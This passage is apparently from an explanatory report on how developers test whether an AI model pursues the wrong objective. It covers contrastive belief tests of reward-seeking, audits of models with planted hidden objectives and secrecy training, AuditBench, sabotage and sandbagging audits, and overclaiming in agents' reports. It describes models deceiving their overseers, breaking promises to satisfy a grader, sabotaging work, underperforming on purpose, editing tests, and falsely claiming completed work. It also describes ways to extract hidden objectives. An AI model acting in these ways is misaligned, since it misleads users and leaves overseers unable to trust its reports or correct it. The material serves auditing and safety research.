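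These proofs assume that the agent plans well, or errs in a known way, and that it pursues the same reward in every environment. A language model may meet neither condition, and one that behaves differently when it recognises a test violates the second. It is also impossible to list every situation a model might encounter.

But the user of the reviewing agent only needs to tell a few candidate objectives apart, not recover the whole objective, and well-chosen inputs make this efficient. If the wrong objective would visibly affect the output half the time on some kind of input, ten clean outputs on such inputs reduce the 5% probability to about 0.005%, far lower than 1,000 random tasks would. Very long files and files that won't open are good candidates. This only works if the tester has already thought of the rival objective and the model doesn't take the unusual input as a sign that it's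 being tested. Experimenters can also keep the request the same and change what the model believes about its grader. Auditors with white-box access can look for differences inside the model where the outputs match.

Knowing how training generalises can help us assess a model's objective before any test begins. A common argument is that training favours simple solutions, and that behaving one way in tests and another in use is an unnecessary complication. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 examples and a standard training method were enough to teach a model to do this. That reply is weak because the examples were designed to teach exactly this behaviour. They show that a model can learn it easily, but not that it would learn it without such examples.

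The argument from simplicity can also fail, because the wrong objective may be the simpler one. Running to the right is simpler than finding a coin, and the X-ray network relied less on recognising pneumonia because it could recognise the hospital.

A track record would be a better guide. If careful audits had found a wrong objective in 1 of every 100 models that a developer trained in much the same way, the developer could reasonably start from an estimate of 1% instead of 5%, and 1,000 clean outputs would then lower it to about 0.4%. But the record is only as reliable as the audits, and it becomes less useful each time the developer changes the training.

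## Can changing the conditions reveal the objective?

A developer who suspects that the reviewing agent is trying to maximise the grader's mark needs a test case where that objective and the user's request lead to different behaviour, like the CoinRun levels with the coin moved. A file that won't open can provide one only if the agent predicts that the grader will mark down incomplete reports. If it predicts that the grader will reward candour, it would mention the file under either objective.

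The developer could therefore keep the files and the request the same and change only what the agent believes about its grader. The user wants to hear about the file in both cases, so an agent that mentions it in only one is trying to satisfy the grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They also count a monitor that watches the model in use as a grader.

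A model is reward-seeking only if beliefs about the grader drive its behavior, so high marks alone don't make it reward-seeking. For example, a model that skips difficult tests out of habit is exploiting its reward, but it isn't reward-seeking unless the habit comes from such beliefs. The definition doesn't specify why a model pursues approval, which might be for its own sake or to avoid modification. A model may also be reward-seeking when it writes code but not in conversation.

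### Why the belief has to be trained in

Models sometimes write about their graders while reasoning. The researchers' companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4.

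Written reasoning about satisfying a grader is good evidence of reward-seeking, but its frequency is a poor measure of how often a model seeks reward. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 versions wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt, for example that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. Højmark and colleagues expected two problems with this. The model might not believe such an odd claim, or it might recognise the staged conflict as a test and do whatever it thought the tester wanted.

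Changing the conditions gave results that depended heavily on details that shouldn't matter. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 leaned towards the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. With one added line that labelled the task "subtle_bug", it leaned away from the grader by 9 and 5 points. One GPT-5.5 transcript includes speculation that the stated preference might be a trap.

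The researchers expected reward-seeking to rise over o3's training, and their own method found that it did. Prompting didn't show this rise, which they also count against it. That argument is partly circular, since they were trying to find out whether reward-seeking rose. The later version of o3 was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to any stated preference. The unstable GPT-5.5 results are a better reason to distrust prompts.

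### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model writes thousands of news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other documents that treat an invented fact as true. The researchers then train the model under test to predict this text, much as in its original training. The later test prompt doesn't mention the fact.

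For each invented preference, about 4,600 documents described what someone wanted. None showed an AI acting on that preference, because otherwise the model might have copied the behaviour.

Giving a model one new belief isn't enough to reveal its objective. Suppose a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts writing them instead of loops. It may be pursuing the reward, or it may be trying to please users and have inferred that they like comprehensions too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned about a fictional EU regulation on coding style and concluded that the leadership must want its code to comply.

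They therefore set the grader against someone else and compared two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions)

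If 70% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second's do, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that follows users has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap near zero. To average over several styles, the researchers used differences in log-odds, because a style that already appears in 95% of programs has little room to become more common.

They did the same with quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against fictional EU law, which they expected to matter little to a model writing code.

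To check the method, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps correctly identified the party each version was trained to please every time. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Still, how the gap changes from one version of a model to another is more reliable evidence than the size of any one gap.

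### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main experiment used an o3 training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested four *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in the run, on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was compared with users, leadership or EU law. The gaps changed much less in comparisons without the grader, so the late checkpoint hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

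Coding style is harmless, so another experiment tested honesty. In one task, an agent needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The agent can keep the promise and report that it failed, or break it and finish the job. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

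| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader would only run the tests. It described its plan as "explicit deception", made the promise and then used the tool.

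The 9% is as important as the 87%, because a tester who saw only the copy with the 9% result would find a model that nearly always kept its word. The tester would have no reason to suspect that this depended on what the model believed about the grader.

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at a rate close to 87% before it was given any of the documents. The documents saying that the grader rewards finishing therefore didn't make it break the promise much more often, while the ones saying that the grader rewards honesty mostly stopped it. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting point, probably because they all discussed honesty and promises at length. This makes the separate percentages hard to interpret, but it should matter less for the difference between them, since both copies were given documents about honesty.

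Each figure comes from a single trained copy. In an earlier check on a smaller model, five repeats of one coding-style setting ended within 4 points of one another, so chance differences between copies probably can't explain a 78-point gap. The pattern also appeared on a second task, in which the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

A more serious rival explanation is that the late checkpoint made more use of what it had read. All four checkpoints could accurately state the grader's preferences when asked, but the late one brought up the documents more often while working. On ten of the 14 task sets, the share of the longest responses that did so rose from about 1% to 11%. The gap still grew when the coding-style analysis was limited to responses that recalled a preference correctly. But on those ten sets, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses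 met that condition, so the check is weak.

The models' reasoning also almost never mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's. In many of the coding-style tests, the model may have considered only the grader and never weighed it against the developer. That would still worry a developer, but it differs from knowingly choosing the grader over the developer, as a model did in the transcript about the promise.

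### Models trained to exploit tests

If the gap measures reward-seeking, it should grow in a model that has learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks and rewarded them for passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version, using list comprehensions in short Python problems and averaging the gap over the three alternatives to the grader.

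The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that specific behavior.

### What this says about released models

These results don't measure the o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training might have reduced the reward-seeking, or it might only have taught the model that graders reward safe-looking behaviour. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The gap between grader and users almost certainly grew on short Python problems, but the estimated probability that it grew on coding tasks involving an ethical dilemma was only 17%.

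The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b is the most direct evidence about a released model. It suggests that the model leans towards what it believes graders reward, at least when choosing between comprehensions and loops. But the model may have found the documents about graders more believable than the others, which would inflate a single figure like this one. The 2-point gap for Kimi K2.5 is even harder to interpret, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and Kimi isn't an OpenAI model.

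The researchers tested the safety-trained GPT-5.5 only with prompts. For other leading models, the evidence is indirect. For example, Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. As Højmark and colleagues note, this doesn't directly measure reward-seeking. A model can be aware of its grader and still do what the user wants.

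A developer could run the contrastive test on its own models before release, but outsiders usually can't, because the test requires further training. A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret, because it might mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or just that it didn't recall the new beliefs from the documents. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall these beliefs in complicated tasks, and they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results.

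Future models may also notice that someone has planted a belief. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for signs of this and found one in which the model wondered whether the information was a red herring. The search could only find doubts that a model had written down.

This test may not clearly detect some motives close to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model whose goal is to be deployed, whatever its reward. If such a model believed that the leadership decides which models to deploy, it might follow the leadership instead of the grader. It would then have a small or negative grader gap and could look well aligned with its developer.

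### Looking for objectives in many outputs

The contrastive test also needs a hypothesis, since someone has to suspect that the grader matters before producing thousands of documents about it. Other methods start from outputs and search for objectives that would explain them. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present one called Obj-Disco. It uses a series of checkpoints and the reward from training, and works in rounds:

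1. It picks prompts where the objectives found so far do worst at explaining the reward.
2. A language model reads the answers that successive checkpoints gave to these prompts, and suggests in a few words what training is encouraging, such as longer responses.
3. The program chooses the suggestion that most improves the explanation.
4. It keeps that suggestion if different models score answers against it in much the same way, and if the scores follow a predictable trend over training.

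The result is a short list of objectives with weights:

reward ≈ w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

The researchers applied this to a small model trained with a public reward model meant to promote helpfulness. One run gave a weight of 0.35 to clear, specific practical advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts, which nobody had told the program to look for.

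Obj-Disco's results varied between runs. It listed a harmful objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, as judged by another model. Asking a language model for a complete list in a single prompt never revealed a harmful objective. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives revealed one in 44.1% of runs, which is not significantly worse than Obj-Disco. Developers would therefore do better to run Obj-Disco several times. If the runs are independent, three would all miss a harmful objective about 7% of the time.

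Finding a harmful objective on the list can also help a developer fix the training. In one case, the researchers replaced the harmful objective with one that discouraged illegal or harmful advice, then retrained the model. Ten further runs of Obj-Disco found no harmful objectives.

Researchers using Obj-Disco tested whether its lists of objectives were complete by training new models on those objectives alone. The new models earned more than 90% of the original models' reward. This shows that the lists are a good stand-in for the reward on those prompts, but models with different objectives can earn similar rewards. In a separate study, people saw an answer from the original model and picked the most similar of four candidates. They chose the Obj-Disco model's answer 35.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They picked it more often than the alternatives, but the resemblance was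 evidently not strong.

Obj-Disco describes which qualities training rewarded and how the outputs changed in response. It can't show whether the model's task objective is to produce those qualities or to win the grader's approval, because both lead to the same outputs as long as the grader rewards those qualities. The contrastive test can distinguish these two objectives, but it would have missed the permissiveness about illegal acts unless someone had thought to test for it.

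A developer could use both methods on the reviewing agent. Obj-Disco might show that the reports had grown more confident over training. The developer could then train one copy of the agent to believe that the grader rewards confident entries while users want to hear about unread files, and another to believe the reverse. If the confident entries appeared only in the first copy, the agent would seem to be writing them for the grader. If they appeared equally in both, they might just be a habit, provided both copies had recalled what they learned about the grader.

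## How well do auditors find an objective that was planted?

If an audit of the reviewing agent finds nothing wrong, the agent may be sound, or the auditors may have missed something. To measure how often auditors miss things, researchers train a model to pursue an objective they have chosen, give the model to auditors who don't know the objective, and check the auditors' answers against it.

The researchers first have to check that they planted what they meant to plant, since a different objective may fit the same training examples.

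### A model that pleases its reward model

The fullest exercise of this kind comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Most of them worked at Anthropic. They wanted a model that does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it has reason to think users would not want it. This is a form of reward-seeking. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and trained it in three stages:

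1. They invented 52 faults in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate and mark down advice to see a doctor. The model trained on synthetic documents, such as food blogs and paper abstracts, that presented these faults as the findings of an Oxford study.
2. The model learned from examples to exploit 47 of the faults, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes that don't need it.
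3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for exploiting the same 47.

One of the 47 was that reward models give very low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. The researchers also trained the model to resist questions designed to expose its objective. As a result, it usually did not reveal the objective.

A model trained this way might have learned only 47 separate habits. To test this, Marks and colleagues looked at the other five faults, which the model had read about in the documents but was never rewarded for exploiting. It exploited these much more often after the second and third stages than before.

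The researchers also tested faults that appeared nowhere in training. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor blocks of computer code, and asked a question about a different article. The model tended to put a needless code block in its answer. It adopted such preferences more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The original Haiku and a copy trained only on the documents showed almost no such difference.

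This is much the same reasoning as in the contrastive test of o3, and it makes a good case that beliefs about reward models caused the behaviour. Without the documents, the model exploited the untrained faults far less, which supports the same conclusion.

### Four teams

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained or what was wrong with it. After an open-ended first stage, they had to explain one of the five untrained faults, the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the faults in reward models and list more than 90% of those faults.

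Three teams had *white-box access*, meaning they could examine the model's weights and internal activity. They also had samples of its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of general text, of which one in 10,000 came from the synthetic documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, had only *black-box access*, meaning they could send the model text and read its replies. They saw no training data.

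Two of the teams used *sparse autoencoders*, a common tool for reading internal activity. At each word, a language model produces long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary:

activity ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

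Features are unlabeled, so an auditor works out what one represents by finding the passages where it activates most strongly. If those passages all discuss faults in reward models, the feature probably relates to that subject.

| Team | Access | How it found the synthetic documents | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White-box, with training data | Entered a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked up the active features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
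| 2 | White-box, with training data | Listed odd behaviours, then looked up the features active on that list | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Searched the training data for names and phrases the model had produced | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Black-box, no training data | Never found them | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Once the first three teams had found the documents, listing the faults was easy. Team 3 found the documents partly by luck. The program that wrote them kept reusing the same fictional names, and a search for one of those names turned up a synthetic document. But the team was about to search for "reward model" anyway because of *prefilling*, a technique in which an auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Team 3 began replies with what looked like private notes, ending "I should remember not to mention", and the model sometimes continued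 by mentioning chocolate or reward models.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but it couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to have each odd habit. The training data would have helped rule this out, because it contained no examples of some of the habits. So an auditor who notices several strange behaviours may not be able to tell what objective they serve.

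The task was possible with black-box access, since the model would describe the Oxford study in detail to anyone who asked about it by name, but Team 4 didn't know to ask. It also had one day for the second stage, while the rules allowed the other teams two, and the teams differed in size and background. The result shows that outsiders can fail where insiders succeed, but one failure isn't enough to estimate how often.

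The three successes are also less impressive because all three teams found documents that stated the secret outright. Marks and colleagues later discovered that Team 1 could have succeeded without a sparse autoencoder. When they searched the training data for text similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, using a small program that had no access to the audited model, the 20th result was a synthetic document.

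Sparse autoencoders worked in some cases where this search failed. For a conversation in which the model slipped chocolate into a recipe, the search usually found nothing useful, but autoencoder features related to reward models were active. Two such features were active in more than 90% of ordinary conversations at the point where the model was about to reply. This suggests that the autoencoders were detecting something in the model itself, not only a resemblance between texts.

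### A copy that kept its secret better

In December 2025, some of the same researchers released a version of the model that anyone can study (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and a simpler training method that compares better and worse answers. The new model also exploited faults it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

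The new model was much better at hiding its objective. Marks and colleagues had found two tricks that got around the secrecy training in the earlier model. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed the invented faults in 1.2% of attempts, and having it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely worked in 11.4%. Both tricks worked on the new model before its secrecy training, but almost never afterwards.

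The researchers still found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active both when the model exploited various faults, such as quoting a country's population for no reason or recommending a film, and when it processed the synthetic documents. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry. The researchers ran no blind audit, so they couldn't say whether someone who didn't know the planted objective would have understood the feature.

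### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

We can't tell how well audits work in general from a single planted objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another praises everything Anthropic researchers show it, and a third writes programs that pass impossible tests by memorising the expected answers.

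Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training models either on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method used only replies that hid the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. This gave 56 models. The researchers report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before being trained not to, and on about 2% after the stronger method. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%.

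The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always talk to the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
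| Completing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

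The three best tools are all black-box. They worked only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without that help, the agent didn't use the tools well. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have tried completing raw text, it never did.

Some tools made the agent worse at auditing. A model adjusted to be more honest often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, and an agent that read its summaries spent much less effort questioning the model directly. But Petri did help with some behaviours. With it, the agent discovered in 41 of 64 runs that a model agreed with users' mistakes, up from 17 without Petri.

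The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. When it audited a model that memorises test answers, a sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding puzzles and missed the behaviour. A person or a stronger agent might have made the connection, so these success rates partly reflect Haiku 4.5's ability.

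How the researchers trained the models affected audit success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but in only 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. On the second group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average in the easiest group, but lowered it by three or four points after the stronger secrecy training.

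The set-up limits what these percentages can show. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The agent was also allowed ten guesses, which made success easier. It only had to describe a behaviour, whereas Marks and colleagues' teams had to explain why the model behaved as it did.

### Audits that include sound models

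In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and included two versions without such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

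The researcher got all five right, giving each of the three saboteurs a probability of sabotage above 97% and the other two less than 50%. The automated agent's report and scores identified only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the damning conversations with the other two, but left them out when summarising thousands of transcripts. The researcher found these conversations by reading the ones with the worst scores.

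The test was meant to be easy. Nobody had trained the sabotage models to hide what they were doing, and some wrote openly in their reasoning that their goal was sabotage. The two versions without sabotage training behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. That made the comparison harder and may explain why the auditors didn't clearly rule out sabotage training in those two.

Auditors did worse when models underperformed on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors could use black-box methods, the models' internal activity and further training, but they couldn't reliably identify which models were sandbagging. A deleted file is easy to recognise as damage, but a poor answer, like the missed flaw in file thirty, may be an ordinary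 mistake.

Developers are now training models specifically to audit. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an auditor for findings that looked alarming and, separately, for naming a planted behaviour. In both cases, the auditor learned to exploit the reward by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. An auditor can therefore have the same gap between the request it is given and its task objective as the model it audits.

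To solve this, they had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included models with nothing planted. Trained this way, Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely reported a planted behaviour in a model that had none. The planted behaviours in this training came from system prompt instructions, but the improvement carried over to AuditBench's models, where the behaviour is in the weights.

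### How reliable white-box tools are now

Newer white-box tools turn a model's internal activity directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. The first describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description should contain the information required for it.

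Agents with this tool did better than those without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed without the model's training data, which Marks and colleagues' three teams had relied on. The researchers also used the tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Its output suggested that the model had sometimes recognised a test without saying so, and other methods supported that interpretation.

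The descriptions can still be wrong. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what a given piece of activity encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Accurate reconstruction is only a proxy for a true description. The two copies could in principle come to share a phrase that works well as a code for some pattern of activity but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative over training, but an auditor can't tell from that whether to trust a particular sentence.

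The most recent assessment from people who build these tools is cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand a model's mechanisms completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

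Lindsey also says the team wants better tools soon because black-box audits will have less evidence to draw on if models write down less of what determines their behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

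### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

These experiments are meant to help us understand models in which nobody has planted an objective. In such a model, an unwanted objective would arise as a side effect of ordinary training, as the coin-chasing agents' tendency to run to the right did.

A planted objective is probably easier to find than one that arises without being planted. The training data may state it outright, as it did for Marks and colleagues' teams, while no document is likely to explain that a reviewing agent cares more about its grader than about the files. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. An objective that developed gradually over all of training might leave changes that are harder to detect. Auditors in an experiment also usually have good reason to suspect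 that there is something to find.

On the other hand, researchers trained most of these models to keep a secret. A model that developed an objective nobody planted might not have had such training, and it might reveal the objective to anyone who asked the right question. Developers auditing their own model also know how they trained it, and they can spend more than a few days on the audit.

Whether planted objectives are easier or harder to find than natural ones probably depends on the auditor's access. Insiders can search the training data, where the planted objective is written, so their success in these experiments is likely to overstate how well they would find a natural one. For outsiders with black-box access, the secrecy training may make the experiments unusually hard. There is little direct evidence either way, because getting it would require finding natural objectives by other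 means and then checking whether an audit would have caught them.

Auditors can also learn from a few cases where the behaviour wasn't planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's researchers used the new text descriptions to help find the training data responsible. But they already knew about the behaviour and only had to find its cause, whereas auditors checking a model before release have to find the behaviour too.

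All this matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose again that a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the reviewing agent has a wrong objective. If an audit would detect it with probability d, and never accuses a sound model, then:

P(wrong objective | audit finds nothing) = 0.05 × (1 − d) / (0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95)

The first three values of d below are success rates from AuditBench. They are only illustrations, because the agent there always made ten guesses and never reported finding nothing.

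| Where the detection rate comes from | d | Chance of a wrong objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, models trained on documents, weaker secrecy training | 87% | 0.7% |
| Best tool, all models | 58% | 2.2% |
| Average tool, models trained on conversations, stronger secrecy training | 22% | 3.9% |
| An objective the audit can't detect | 0% | 5% |

A clean audit could therefore reduce the developer's worry to about a seventh of its earlier level, or barely reduce it. The developer doesn't know which row applies, because nobody has measured d for objectives that arise naturally.

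Repeating the same audit has limited value because it tends to miss the same things each time. With no extra tools, the AuditBench agent discovered the models' concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it discovered opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one of the models. When the agent could also use prefilling with a helper, it discovered that opposition in 15 of 16 runs. A developer with time for several audits should therefore vary the methods.

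The developer can also test the audit on a case close to the real one. They could train a few copies of the reviewing agent to skim every file after the twenty-fifth but still write confident entries, and train some of those copies to hide it. The auditors would then examine the altered copies along with the real agent and some copies without the fault. If the auditors caught only half of the altered copies, the developer would know not to rely much on a report that finds no fault in the real agent. Even if they caught all of them, the result would apply only to faults that someone had thought to plant.

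## Can a model's report of its own work be trusted?

Few users can have the work audited, so when the reviewing agent finishes its forty files, they usually have only its report to go on. The agent has better evidence, because the text it works from records which files it opened. An accurate report should therefore be easy to write.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt found that models often don't report their own work accurately. When Greenblatt used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, then leading models, on long and difficult jobs, they tended to stop early, claim to have finished, and play down problems.

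In one case, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a different way of running several tasks at once. It added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and in its summary the model described the leftover code as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really converted the program, the model replied that it hadn't. In another case, a script for setting up new machines failed with errors, and the model just reported that the task was done.

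Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that across many kinds of task, the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. It resembles reward-seeking, but Greenblatt suspects it comes from a collection of habits that scored well in training rather than one coherent goal. Greenblatt mainly blames training on work that graders find hard to check. The parts that models skipped were typically the harder ones, where a program couldn't easily confirm success. That fits Greenblatt's explanation, but models would also skip those parts if they found them too difficult.

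This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt acknowledges that it was unusual, since many of the jobs ran for a long time without supervision and were close to the limit of what the models could do. Greenblatt also hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, though one observation comes close. To stop models from quitting early, Greenblatt let them finish only after they stated, in a set sentence, that they had completed the task and a checklist. They sometimes stated this when it was plainly untrue.

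Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would become much rarer within a year on comparably demanding jobs, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Greenblatt thought something similar would very likely persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it.

In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company accepted most of these observations but not the overall conclusion. The employee saw little sign that models scheme against their developers or deliberately cover up mistakes, as models this capable might have done. Habits that make work look better than it is are also easier to detect than a deliberate strategy. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but was less sure that models never cover up mistakes.

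Another commenter runs a company that scans software for security problems. When models found nothing wrong, they tended to report things that were true but harmless, such as a page loading code from Google Analytics. If the reviewing agent's task objective were to produce a report that the grader accepts, it would similarly report harmless facts about forty flawless files.

Users disagree about how common such behaviour is. Under *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a commenter who thought models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding objected that the other side relied too much on personal experience. Greenblatt's account also relies too much on personal experience, so counts are helpful.

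### Counting unread files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents jobs much like the forty-file review. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five of them:

- auditing the code of a billing service for security flaws
- reviewing the configuration of a company's servers
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release
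- checking a collection of mathematical proofs
- turning a software team's backlog into a plan

The files for each job fit within every tested model's context window, and the researchers didn't break any tools or hide any files. The prompts also asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

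The researchers say that an agent *overclaims* when its final response reports work that its own record shows it did not do. They used a lenient measure of what an agent had read. A program counted a file as "touched" if the output of the agent's tools included even one line that appears in no other file of that job. The line could come from a search result or have been read only by a helper agent, so a 900-line file could count as touched after the agent had seen one line. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

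Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files and judged what the agent had disclosed. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each job.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
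| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the user, either by saying they had done a complete review or by not mentioning the untouched files.

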